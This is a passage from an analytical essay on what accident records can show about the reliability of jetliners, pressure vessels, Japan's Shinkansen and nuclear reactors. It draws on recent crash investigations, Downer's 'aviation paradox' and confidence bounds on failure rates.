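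That explanation is incomplete, because the helicopter chart and the approach path were enough to show the danger. A helicopter flying along the river's east bank at the maximum permitted height would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane descending normally to runway 33. FAA rules required an annual review of the chart, but the NTSB found no evidence that the agency had carried one out. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify those involved.

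The UPS crash followed a different kind of misreading, in which engineers misunderstood how a part could fail. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 tore away from the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the aircraft crashed just beyond the runway, killing its three pilots and 12 people on the ground. NTSB (2026) hopes to publish its final report by May 2027, so the explanation is still based on laboratory examinations and evidence from a hearing in May 2026.

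The rear of the MD-11's engine mount hangs from two side-by-side metal lugs that hold a single steel bearing. Fatigue cracks started at a groove on the inside of the bearing's outer ring and eventually split the ring in two. A broken ring changes how the lugs share the load, and both lugs cracked and broke.

Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that investigators found ten earlier failures of the same kind of bearing. Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's original manufacturer, knew of seven, and the FAA knew of four. Only two were known to both, and one was known to neither.

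The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures neither organisation knew about. The FAA knew of two of Boeing's seven, or 29%. If it also knew of 29% of all the failures, its four reports imply a total of about 14 instead of ten. The numbers are very small, and the estimate assumes that telling Boeing made an airline neither more nor less likely to tell the FAA. The estimate also cannot include broken bearings that no mechanic had noticed. UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s after the crash and found broken rings on three of them. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), these bearings are so deep inside the mount that mechanics can hardly see a problem without removing the engine.

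Boeing nevertheless had enough reports to question its view of the danger. In the first failure, in 2002, the ring broke in half and one of the lugs bent. In September 2007 mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board decided this was not a safety issue. It reasoned that the crack would hardly grow, that one lug would hold if the other failed, and that mechanics would find any damage during visual inspections. But the lugs were poor backups for each other, because a single broken bearing could overload both.

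This judgement influenced later decisions. Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove and in 2008 recommended the new version in a service letter, which manufacturers generally use for routine information. The letter did not mention the cracked lug. In 2011 Boeing revised the letter to tell airlines about four bearing failures, which it concluded would not endanger a flight, according to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. The revised letter still allowed airlines to install the old design. UPS read both letters and did not change its maintenance. In 2014 Boeing asked to postpone the first advanced inspection of the lugs and other structures from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed.

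A single bent lug was evidence that a broken bearing could damage the structure holding the engine, so engineers did not need a trend to recognize the risk. A lug that cracked after 6,058 flights was evidence that the damage could come early. FAA officials testified that four reports spread over several years would not have been enough to show a trend, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*. That is plausible, because Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year and only 50 to 100 lead to a compulsory order. But an FAA adviser, Melanie Violette, testified that the agency might well have judged the risk differently if information about the cracked lug had reached its review process.

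Earlier engineers seem to have understood the danger. The former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the original manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had described failures of this kind of ring as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, so engineers could not check its assumptions against later failures.

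## Why the jetliner record is strong evidence

The collision near Washington and the loss of the UPS cargo aircraft were two of the eight fatal airline accidents in 2025. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights that year. The most common were tail strikes, landing-gear problems, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Between 2021 and 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016.

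A record with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, but the jetliner record is large enough to measure the rate itself. IATA's averages imply about 31 fatal accidents in 172 million flights over the last five years. Allowing for chance, the true rate was very likely between one per 3.9 million flights and one per 8.2 million. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 49 fatal accidents in the same number of flights, and the chance of 31 or fewer would be less than 1%, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement.

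### Failures of the aircraft and failures in its operation

Passengers care about fatal accidents from any cause, but judging the reliability of the aircraft itself requires separating broken parts from mistakes in flying. Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents to large jets between 2016 and 2025, excluding any whose cause is still unknown. The main category was failure of an engine or another component in five of them, loss of control in flight in six, and running off the runway, touching down short or landing badly in another six.

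It is not always clear whether a crash should count as a component failure. Boeing's regional tables put the 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia under component failure, but they list no component failures for airlines in Asia and the Pacific. The Indonesian MAX crash must therefore be in another category, although both crashes began with a false sensor reading.

Boeing's regional figures imply about 285 million departures in those ten years, or roughly 600 million flight hours. Five fatal component failures in that time is about 8 per billion hours, and allowing for chance, the true rate is very likely between 3 and 19. Regulators set a target of less than one failure per billion hours for each catastrophic failure condition separately. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 such conditions, so the target allows the whole aircraft about 100 catastrophic failures per billion hours.

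The record is strong evidence that jetliners as a group meet this overall allowance by a wide margin, but it cannot show that any one system meets its own target, because all large jets together have flown fewer than 2 billion hours.

Boeing also gives lifetime rates for each type of aircraft. In the table, a fatal loss is an accident from any cause that both killed someone, on board or outside the aircraft, and destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond economic repair.

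| Aircraft | Fatal losses | Per million departures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 | 0.65–1.14 |
| Boeing 737-300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.17–0.41 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 | 0.03–0.98 |
| Airbus A320 family, original engines | 14 | 0.07 | 0.04–0.12 |
| Airbus A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 | 0.001–0.22 |

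Until the MAX, each new generation of 737 had about a third of the fatal-loss rate of the one before. The aircraft account for only part of that improvement, because the early 737s did much of their flying when airports, training and navigation were worse. The interval for the MAX's rate is very wide because it is based on two crashes. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because both crashes had the same cause.

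### The aviation paradox

Service data match the regulators' predictions, at least for whole aircraft. Downer argues this should be surprising and calls it the aviation paradox.

A regulator has to decide whether an airliner is safe before it carries passengers, so the formal evidence comes from tests and calculations. No test can last a billion hours, so engineers test components separately and, where one can take over from another, multiply their failure probabilities. The result is right only if the tests resemble real service in every way that matters, and nobody can list everything that might matter. For example, engineers test engines by firing dead birds into them from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but specialists still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

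Multiplying failure probabilities can also give a badly wrong answer. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. If each engine had a 1 in 50,000 chance of stopping in a given hour, and they failed independently, all four would stop in the same hour about once in 6 billion billion hours. The industry thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. But the aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. The engines restarted after it descended out of the cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

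Seven years later the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. Engineers had considered that impossible as well. Backups also need a mechanism to detect a failure and switch over. Engineers can't protect that mechanism just by duplicating it, because the duplicates would need another mechanism to choose between them.

Errors like these matter much more at extreme levels of reliability. As Downer explains, going from 99.99% to 99.999% means anticipating events that are ten times as rare, and each further nine means anticipating events ten times rarer still. Designing an ultra-reliable aircraft should be as hard as assessing one, because engineers can remove only the weaknesses they have found.

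### Downer's explanation

Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that regulators look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the proposed changes will do no harm, and expect about the same reliability again. In his view, they do not really predict reliability from tests and calculations, although their documents present it that way. Relying on past performance works because of service experience, design stability and recursive practice, a term he takes from the historian Edward Constant.

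Service experience gives regulators a failure rate and exposes rare problems that tests missed. Design stability, the industry's reluctance to depart from designs with long service, keeps that experience relevant to the next aircraft. Recursive practice means investigating each failure and using the findings to refine the design.

Investigations, extensive flying and stable designs depend on one another. An investigation might find that metal fatigues unusually fast around one arrangement of rivets when a particular manufacturing flaw meets damp, salty air. Such a combination occurs only after an enormous amount of flying. The lesson is of little use if the manufacturer's next aircraft has no such rivets, so manufacturers can accumulate lessons only by keeping most of the design the same. Boeing collects its lessons in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers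 consult when they start planning a new airliner.

Downer thinks that predicting reliability requires only service experience and a stable design. An army that has used thousands of rifles knows how often they fail, and can expect the next batch to fail about as often, without knowing why any of them failed. Engineers need to investigate failures when they want the next aircraft to fail less often than the last.

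That is true if the aircraft and the way it is used stay exactly the same. But every new airliner changes something, and to judge whether a change matters, a regulator needs to know why earlier aircraft failed or kept working. Statistics on earlier 737s could have shown how often their sensors gave false readings, but not that MCAS would turn a false reading into a crash. So investigation seems more important than Downer allows, even for prediction.

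### Fly-by-wire controls and composite airframes

Two large changes, fly-by-wire controls and composite airframes, are hard to reconcile with design stability. Fly-by-wire computers send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically, replacing most of the older cables and rods. Composite airframes use carbon fibre set in plastic in place of much of the aluminium. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers consider the move to composites a radical innovation.

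Downer replies that manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used both technologies for decades. Armed forces accept more risk in return for performance, so they provide what he calls an unofficial test programme for civil aviation. He takes Slayton and Spinardi's finding as a sign of how cautious the industry is, if its engineers regard even these changes as radical.

This reply makes his theory hard to test, because no accident record could count against it if successful changes are classed as modest and unsuccessful ones, like Concorde's, as radical. He also concedes elsewhere that regulators cannot define a "light modification" exactly. Military aircraft also do different work from airliners, so their service is better evidence of how a technology can fail than of how often it will fail in airliners.

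A fairer test of calculations is how well they have worked where designers had little relevant service experience to draw on. Boeing gave the 787 large lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners, and estimated that one would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been correct, the chance of two such events by then would have been about 1 in 20,000. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation. This strongly supports Downer's view that calculations cannot replace experience.

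The 787's composite fuselage has done much better, with no fatal accident attributed to structural failure. Design stability can explain that only if military experience with composites counts. Another possible explanation is that engineers understood well how the material fails and used that knowledge to set safety margins. They had no such margins for software or a novel battery installation.

Fly-by-wire is harder for Downer to explain, because the aircraft that use it have the best record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations, and the fourth has fly-by-wire controls. Over the past ten years, the fourth generation had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the third. The newer aircraft's computers can stop a pilot from stalling or exceeding other limits, and Airbus reports a 91% lower rate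 of fatal accidents from loss of control.

Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of all fourth-generation flights in 2025. The mix of airlines also differs between the two generations. But the gap is large enough that the new controls probably account for some of it. A new technology can add ways to fail and still make flying safer if it prevents a much more common kind of accident.

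New cockpit technology can also cause trouble while crews are getting used to it. The A320, the first fourth-generation airliner, had three fatal crashes in its first four years. Investigators mostly attributed the crashes to how the crews had flown the aircraft and used its automation, and did not find that the fly-by-wire computers had failed.

### What the calculations contribute

Regulators claim less for their calculations than Downer's account suggests. They derived the one-in-a-billion target from service experience. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a goal of one serious accident in 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, then divided it equally among the 100 catastrophic conditions they assumed. Their guidance tells manufacturers to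 use probability calculations to support engineering judgement, not replace it.

A calculation can be useful in this role even if its final number is wrong. To produce it, engineers have to list the ways a system could fail, trace the effects of each failure and look for causes that several failures share. That work can reveal that a change is bigger than it looks. But it is dangerous for a manufacturer or regulator to treat the final number as a measurement, as Boeing's battery estimate shows.

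### Training, warning systems and air traffic control

Downer mainly explains why aircraft rarely break. According to Boeing, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the decade ending in 2015 and the decade ending in 2025. Component failures now account for about 16% of fatal accidents. Fewer component failures could explain the whole fall only if such failures had caused about two-thirds of fatal accidents in the earlier decade. Most of the improvement almost certainly came from preventing other kinds of accident.

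Some of those improvements were still changes to the aircraft. Third-generation jets introduced electronic cockpit displays, better navigation and systems that warn crews of high ground ahead. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a plane still under their control into terrain was 87% lower for these jets than for the second generation. During the same period, airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains pilots to share work and challenge one another's mistakes. Airbus also credits regulation and safety culture. The changes overlapped, so comparing generations cannot show how much each change contributed.

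Comparing airlines gives a rough idea of how much operation matters. In 2025, IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09. Between 2021 and 2025, jets operated by African airlines had 5.37 accidents per million flights, while those operated by North Asian airlines had 0.14. African airlines often fly older aircraft, but many of the models are the same, and age alone is unlikely to explain a 38-fold difference. Much of the difference probably comes from maintenance, training, airports and air traffic control.

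A jetliner's record is evidence about the aircraft together with the people and equipment that support it, so an airline with poor maintenance cannot assume it will match the world average just because it flies the same model.

### How durable the record is

The practices that produced the record could weaken before the accident rate rises. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019 to 2023. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa. The industry does not learn from every accident, although Downer is right that it investigates some crashes unusually thoroughly.

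Operating conditions are changing too. Airlines reported 67% more jamming of satellite navigation in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more spoofing, in which false signals give an aircraft the wrong position. IATA says backup systems help crews keep flying safely. But terrain warnings often depend on satellite positions, so a good record from years with little interference is weaker evidence of how well those warnings work now.

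#### The door-plug failure

In January 2024, a door plug came out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. The plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for repairs and closed it without refitting its four bolts. A long record for the design was not good evidence that this aircraft was safe, because the aircraft did not match the design.

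Downer, writing soon after the event, considered it more worrying than its harm suggested, because missing bolts are an ordinary error that factory checks should catch. When a manufacturer is responsible for a failure, the cause is usually a subtler mistake that its tests and models did not reveal. He calls such failures "rational accidents", because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs.

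Downer's deeper concern is about manufacturers' judgement. Keeping designs stable means giving up profitable innovations for safety benefits that managers cannot easily measure, and regulators cannot write rules that cover every such choice. He sees the missing bolts, the MAX crashes and the problems with the Starliner spacecraft as signs that Boeing had become less willing to make that trade. He acknowledges that these are few cases to support such a large conclusion.

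Accident statistics would be slow to show a decline in reliability. Large jets had five fatal component failures in the last decade. If the underlying rate doubled, the next decade would bring about ten, but even the old rate has a 3% chance of producing ten or more. It could therefore take ten years for a doubling to become clear. Most aircraft flying today were also designed long ago, so the current accident rate is weak evidence of how well manufacturers are making decisions now. Inspections and counts of factory defects should reveal a decline much earlier.

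#### The Air India crash

On 12 June 2025 an Air India 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the first fatal loss of a 787. Before then, the fleet had made roughly 5 million flights in almost 14 years without a fatal loss, which by the rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.6 fatal losses per million flights.

The upper bound on the 787's fatal accident rate was more than five times the average for large jets over the past decade, which was about 0.11 per million departures. The record had ruled out a very dangerous aircraft, since one with ten times the average rate would have had less than a 1% chance of such a record. But it could not show that the 787 was safer than other jets, because an aircraft with the average rate would have had a 58% chance of the same record. The fleet had flown about 30 million hours, which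 gives an upper bound of one fatal accident per 10 million hours. That rate is the same as the regulators' goal for all of an aircraft's systems together.

For the same reason, a single crash is weak evidence that the 787 is worse than average. One loss in 5 million flights is a rate of 0.2 per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 1.1. The crash's implications for the aircraft's reliability depend mainly on its cause.

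India's accident investigators published a preliminary report a month later. They found that the engines' fuel switches moved to "cutoff" three seconds after the aircraft left the ground (Aviation World, *Preliminary Report*). The two switches moved within a second of each other, and both engines lost thrust (DW, 2025). The investigators drew no conclusions and assigned no blame (Fortune, *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash*, 2025). They had found no technical fault at that stage (Pavithran, *Air India crash probe*).

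One possible technical explanation was a fault in the locks that prevent crews from moving these switches by accident. In 2018 the FAA had warned airlines that such locks could disengage. In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the crashed aircraft's locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). That makes a faulty lock less likely but does not establish who or what moved the switches. *Air India Crash* (2026) adds that specialists in Seattle were still examining the thrust control module, which contains the switches, and that a minister described the final report as nearly finished. At the start of August, investigators had still not published a full report, according to *Indien* (2026) from the German aviation site aero.de.

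The published statistics already differ because of this uncertainty. IATA includes the crash in its 2025 totals, while Boeing and Airbus leave it out until investigators establish the cause, so Boeing's table still lists a fatal-loss rate of zero for the 787. If investigators find a fault in the aircraft, the crash will count as a failure of the 787, and engineers will know what to fix across the fleet. If they find that a pilot moved the switches by mistake, it will count as an operational failure. Both manufacturers exclude deliberate acts such as sabotage, so the 787's published rate could remain zero if someone moved the switches to crash the aircraft.

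## Pressure vessels, high-speed trains and nuclear reactors compared

Pressure vessels, Japan's high-speed trains and nuclear power reactors have all been in service for more than 60 years, but none of their records supports as broad a claim of reliability as the jetliners' record does. Each record has different gaps.

### Pressure vessels

A pressure vessel is a closed container, such as a boiler or gas tank, whose contents push outwards on its walls. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) explains that early steam boilers exploded far more often than modern ones because manufacturers built them before anyone properly understood how they failed. For decades, designers learned mainly from accidents.

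Pressure vessels eventually became so reliable that British engineers had to survey thousands of them to estimate a failure rate. *Characteristics of Pipe System Failures in Light Water Reactors* (Basin and Burns, 1977) gives the results of two such surveys. Both counted service in system-years, where a system is a boiler or other vessel with its piping. The table covers only failures of the vessels themselves.

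| Survey | System-years | Catastrophic failures | Other failures | Catastrophic failures per million system-years | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Warwick | 100,300 | 4 | 33 | 40 | 91 |
| Smith and Warwick | 105,402 | 5 | 78 | 47 | 100 |

Most of the other failures were defects that had not leaked: 30 of the 33 in Phillips and Warwick's survey and 57 of the 78 in Smith and Warwick's. Somebody had to look for those defects, so the low rate of catastrophic failure applies only to vessels that owners inspect and repair.

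Operating mistakes caused all four of the catastrophic vessel failures in Phillips and Warwick's survey and three of the five in Smith and Warwick's. Like the jetliner record, the surveys are therefore evidence about the equipment together with the people who run it.

Exposure is much larger for one simple kind of vessel, the steel tank that stores liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) for heating and transport. In *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure*, O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004) looked for tanks that had suddenly broken apart in normal use because of a manufacturing defect. They searched ten databases holding roughly 20,000 separate incidents and found four candidates, but no clear case. Small tanks had accumulated about 680 million vessel-years, which gives an upper bound of 4.4 failures per billion vessel-years. The bound for large tanks is much higher,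 about 0.9 failures per million vessel-years, because they had accumulated only 3.4 million vessel-years.

The bound for small tanks is thousands of times lower than the rates in the British surveys, but the two cover different kinds of failure. O'Donnell and colleagues excluded breaks caused by corrosion, fire or excessive pressure, so they would probably not have counted most of the operating mistakes in the British surveys.

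The search also shows that a database can easily miss a failure. One of the four candidates, a carbon dioxide tank that failed catastrophically in Britain in 1986, appeared in only one of the ten databases. Those databases mainly cover Europe and North America, but half of the small tanks' exposure came from elsewhere. Excluding that half doubles the bound to about 9 per billion, which is still very low.

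#### Design codes and proof tests

Manufacturers follow design codes, which set rules for features including wall thickness, steel and welding. O'Donnell and colleagues note that the main codes had been fairly stable for more than 20 years, so the record of old tanks is reasonable evidence about new ones. Service conditions are also mild, since commercial LPG hardly corrodes the tanks from inside and their pressure changes too little to cause significant fatigue.

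Before a tank enters service, engineers fill it with water and raise the pressure well above the design level, for example to 1.4 times that level. A tank with a dangerous crack should break during this proof test. The overload also makes smaller cracks less likely to spread later, as an overload did in De Havilland's Comet test section. Every LPG tank goes through the proof test, so here the overload protects all of them.

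O'Donnell and colleagues estimated the proof test's benefit by simulating a large tank in Scotland 10 million times at −10°C, varying its cracks and the toughness of its steel. The tank broke in 7,003 simulations without the test's screening and in 58 with it. When they also accounted for the overload's effect on later crack growth, it broke in five.

A large tank is estimated to fail less than once in 10 million years of normal operation. The record without failures can't support that figure alone, because the upper bound it gives on the failure rate is nine times higher. The estimate also relies on simulations, whose assumptions about weld defects came from the nuclear industry's examinations of thick-walled vessels.

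Knowing how cracks grow can also show whether a vessel will leak before it breaks, which would give a warning. In *An Analysis of a 100 te Storage Vessel*, Smith calculated that a crack in the weld of one large LPG tank could reach about 92 mm at operating pressure before the tank broke, if the manufacturer had used heat to relieve stresses left by welding. A crack that can grow this long should first pass through the wall and leak. Without the heat treatment, the crack could reach only about 25 mm before the tank broke. Smith considered survey statistics useful for broad categories of vessel, but thought engineers needed calculations like these to judge a particular tank.

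#### Carrying the figures over to reactor vessels

Most power reactors keep their fuel and cooling water inside a thick steel pressure vessel. Early reactors had seen too little service to provide a useful failure rate, so engineers used one from other industries. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Technical report on analysis of pressure vessel statistics* used the record of vessels in fossil-fuelled power stations to assess reactor vessels.

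A 1975 conference paper, *Optimization of Inservice Inspection of Pressure Vessels*, cites estimates that a reactor vessel would break open at most once in 100,000 to 1 million vessel-years, at 99% confidence. Showing this from service records would take between 460,000 and 4.6 million vessel-years, even with no failures. Each British survey covered only about 100,000 system-years and found failures, with a 99% upper bound of about 120 per million system-years. Most of the claimed reliability therefore depends on reasons to think reactor vessels are better than ordinary ones.

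Stricter manufacturing and inspection are good reasons, but neutrons from a reactor's core also make the surrounding steel and welds more brittle (Simonen, Doctor and colleagues, 2013). Boilers don't face this danger, so years of boiler operation, however many, don't test for it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has calculated that the risk of a crack going right through the vessel wall is low in all operating pressurised-water reactors, the most common type. But another NRC report mentions unexpected deterioration of materials as plants aged, so engineers cannot assume that they know every process that matters.

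Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), no longer expects failure statistics to establish whether a vessel is reliable enough. ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024) tells inspectors that the most reliable components generally lack adequate reliability data, so assessment rests mainly on established engineering practice. An operator who wants to treat a vessel bursting as too unlikely to plan for faces a high burden of proof. ONR expects evidence beyond compliance with design codes, including independent inspection, repeat examinations, tests of the steel and calculations of crack growth.

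### The Shinkansen

Japan's high-speed railway, the Shinkansen, opened between Tokyo and Osaka on 1 October 1964. According to the nippon.com article *Safety and Convenience*, no passenger has ever died in a derailment or collision on the full-standard network. This network excludes the lines where Shinkansen trains run on converted ordinary track, which has level crossings.

The claim also leaves out other kinds of death. *Safety record*, a post on a web forum, mentions suicides and one person killed by closing doors. In 2015 a passenger set himself on fire aboard a train, killing himself and another passenger. The statement by Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, that there have been no passenger fatalities since 1964 is accurate only if such deaths are excluded.

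People often describe the record in passengers, but the number of train runs is a better measure of exposure because passengers on the same train share most of its dangers. JR Central's *About the Shinkansen* reports that about 7.0 billion passengers have used the original line, the Tokaido Shinkansen. Treating each passenger as a separate trial, despite these shared dangers, would give an upper bound of one death in 2.3 billion journeys.

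According to JR Central, the line carried 432,000 passengers a day on 372 trains in 2023, or about 1,160 passengers per train. At that average, carrying 7.0 billion passengers would have taken about 6 million runs. This estimate is plausible because it falls between the 1.3 million runs the line would have made in 60 years at its original 60 trains a day and the 8.1 million it would have made at 372.

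The Tokaido line's six million runs without a fatal derailment or collision give an upper bound of 0.5 such accidents per million runs. The world's airlines had about 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025. If the Tokaido line had the same rate per run, it would have had a 34% chance of its clean record. The record therefore cannot show that a Shinkansen run is less likely than a flight to end in a fatal accident. Adding the other lines would lower the bound, but their total runs are harder to estimate reliably from passenger numbers because train sizes and loads differ.

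The case for the Shinkansen's safety is stronger than the count alone would make it, because its engineers removed several common causes of railway accidents. Automatic train control slows a train as it approaches another, whatever the driver does. The full-standard lines have no level crossings. The Government of Japan's *The Shinkansen* adds that the original facilities were for high-speed trains only, so operating conditions are unusually well controlled. Those conditions have still changed. The fastest trip between Tokyo and Osaka took four hours in 1964 and now takes 2 hours 21 minutes, so millions of early runs tested the railway at lower speeds than today's.

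Japan has no crash-protection standards for Shinkansen trains because engineers rely on preventing collisions, according to *Safety and Convenience*. The trains' clean record is evidence that prevention works, but it provides almost no evidence of how passengers would fare in a collision.

A fatal crash would almost certainly be noticed, and investigators also look at lesser events. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident* lists accidents and serious incidents separately. In December 2017, staff noticed a burning smell and strange noises on a Shinkansen train but let it continue for hours. At Nagoya, inspectors found a crack almost all the way through part of the frame that holds the wheels, yet the journey would be a success in a record that counted only deaths.

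#### Earthquakes

An earthquake is a common cause that can derail several trains at once, and no strong earthquake struck during most of the 6 million runs. Guinness World Records' *Safest high-speed rail network* reports that an earthquake on 23 October 2004 derailed eight of a train's ten cars without casualties. In March 2022 another earthquake derailed a passenger train in northern Japan, again without killing anyone.

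Two derailments without a death are very weak evidence that passengers would survive a third. The rule of three does not work for so few trials, but solving (1 − *p*)² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 78% on the chance that such a derailment kills someone. The danger depends partly on whether the train stays upright and whether another train is approaching.

Engineers have better evidence than those two escapes because they know something about how earthquakes spread. Japan Trains Live describes a system that detects seismic waves, cuts the power and applies the brakes before the strongest shaking arrives. But a nearby earthquake gives only a few seconds' warning, and a train travelling at 285 km/h needs more than a minute to stop. The Shinkansen's record is therefore much better evidence about its signalling than about how it would fare in a major earthquake directly beneath a busy line.

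### Nuclear reactors

Core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt, has caused three major accidents at power stations: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. This count excludes smaller episodes of melted fuel at early reactors. According to Downer, about 400 power reactors were operating just before Fukushima. Running 400 reactors for 50 years would produce 20,000 reactor-years, close to the world's total.

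Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is one per 6,700. Allowing for chance, the true rate was very likely between one per 2,300 and one per 32,000. Counting each of the three Fukushima meltdowns separately brings the total to five, or one per 4,000, but a single tsunami caused all three. Downer cites published estimates of one per 3,000, and of between one per 1,300 and one per 3,600. They date from 2011 and 2012, when the world had accumulated fewer reactor-years.

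Calculated rates are lower, but the accidents are stronger evidence against some than against others. In 1975 the US government study WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years should bring one accident on average, and the chance of three or more would be 8%. The accidents are therefore only modest evidence that the figure was too low. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 0.1%, so that rate is not credible as an average for reactors to date.

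Designers of some recent reactors calculate that core-damage accidents will occur less than once in a million reactor-years. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take 3 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 7,500 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

#### Can service data test the calculations?

Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied for their operating record to test the calculations about them. Even if every reactor operating in 2011 had run since the beginning of the nuclear age without an accident, he writes, their combined operating time would have been about a tenth of what was needed to demonstrate the required reliability.

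The variety of designs makes the problem worse. Reactors differ in cooling method and generation, and builders adapt even nominally identical plants to local risks such as floods and earthquakes. Suppose 50 reactors share a design and each has run for 40 years without core damage. Those 2,000 reactor-years give an upper bound on the accident rate of one per 670 reactor-years, far above any rate a regulator would accept.

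After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that other plants had different designs. Downer accepts that this may be a reason to exclude the accidents from another plant's record, but argues that the accident-free years of plants with different designs must then be excluded too.

He concludes that nuclear regulators, unlike aviation regulators, actually have to predict reliability from tests and models. He thinks governments should study the consequences of meltdowns and prepare for them, instead of treating them as too unlikely to matter. He also questions building several reactors on one site, where one failure can endanger the others.

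Defenders of the calculations can reply that reactors produce useful evidence without melting down. Pumps, valves and pipes fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Basin and Burns studied 237 pipe failures, from cracks to complete ruptures, that American operators had reported by August 1976, after only about 250 plant-years. The most common identified cause in these reactors was vibration, whereas earlier surveys had found that pipes mostly failed through relatively few large cycles of stress.

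Operators can also learn from one another's plants, even though the plants differ. After cracks appeared in cooling pipes at some American boiling-water reactors, regulators formed a study group in January 1975, and inspectors examined the pipes at 23 plants of that type. Downer accepts that some lessons apply to different designs, such as not putting all the backup generators underground, but thinks they are fewer and less detailed than the lessons airlines share.

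These data have the usual weaknesses of failure reports. Basin and Burns found that most of the reports came from 1974 to 1976, after reporting rules had tightened, so the increase in reports did not show that pipes were getting worse. About a third of the reports gave no cause. Five plants accounted for more than half the pipe failures at boiling-water reactors, so an average rate is a poor guide to any one plant.

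Precursor studies use smaller events to estimate the rate of core damage. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and escaped damage, but a similar sequence led to the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later. The NRC has studied such precursors since 1979. For each event, analysts estimate the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too. They add up these probabilities and divide by the reactor-years covered. Assessors can estimate an accident rate from near misses between aircraft in a similar way.

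If 1,000 reactor-years include 50 precursors, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to core damage, the estimated rate of core damage is one per 100,000 reactor-years. This method uses far more evidence than a count of meltdowns, but the probabilities come partly from the models that the study is supposed to check. If those probabilities are ten times too low, the estimate will also be ten times too low.

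Failures with a common cause are the most likely reason for such an error. Routine tests can measure how often each of a plant's backup generators fails to start, but not how often a flood would disable them all. Downer points out that Fukushima's safety assessments underestimated tsunamis and wrongly treated failures of the backup generators as independent.

Component data and precursor studies are therefore useful for finding weaknesses and measuring common faults, but they cannot confirm a core-damage rate of one in a million. The fleet's accidents can refute a very optimistic average rate, and precursors can show that part of a calculation is wrong, so Downer goes too far when he writes that there is no empirical evidence of whether even the longest-serving reactors are as safe as experts calculated. He is right that neither accidents nor precursors can establish the rate for one particular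 design.

The table compares the three technologies on each of the four conditions.

| Condition | Pressure vessels | Shinkansen | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, independent exposure | Very large for small LPG tanks, much smaller for other types | About 6 million runs on the Tokaido line, but few strong earthquakes | About 20,000 reactor-years, and reactors on one site can fail together |
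| Knowledge of how failures happen | Strong for cracks, weaker for operating mistakes and ageing reactor vessels | Strong for collisions, weaker for earthquakes | Good for components, weaker for common causes |
| Stable design and conditions | Good for LPG tanks, but radiation makes reactor vessels different | Controlled track, but faster trains than in 1964 | Many designs, adapted to each site |
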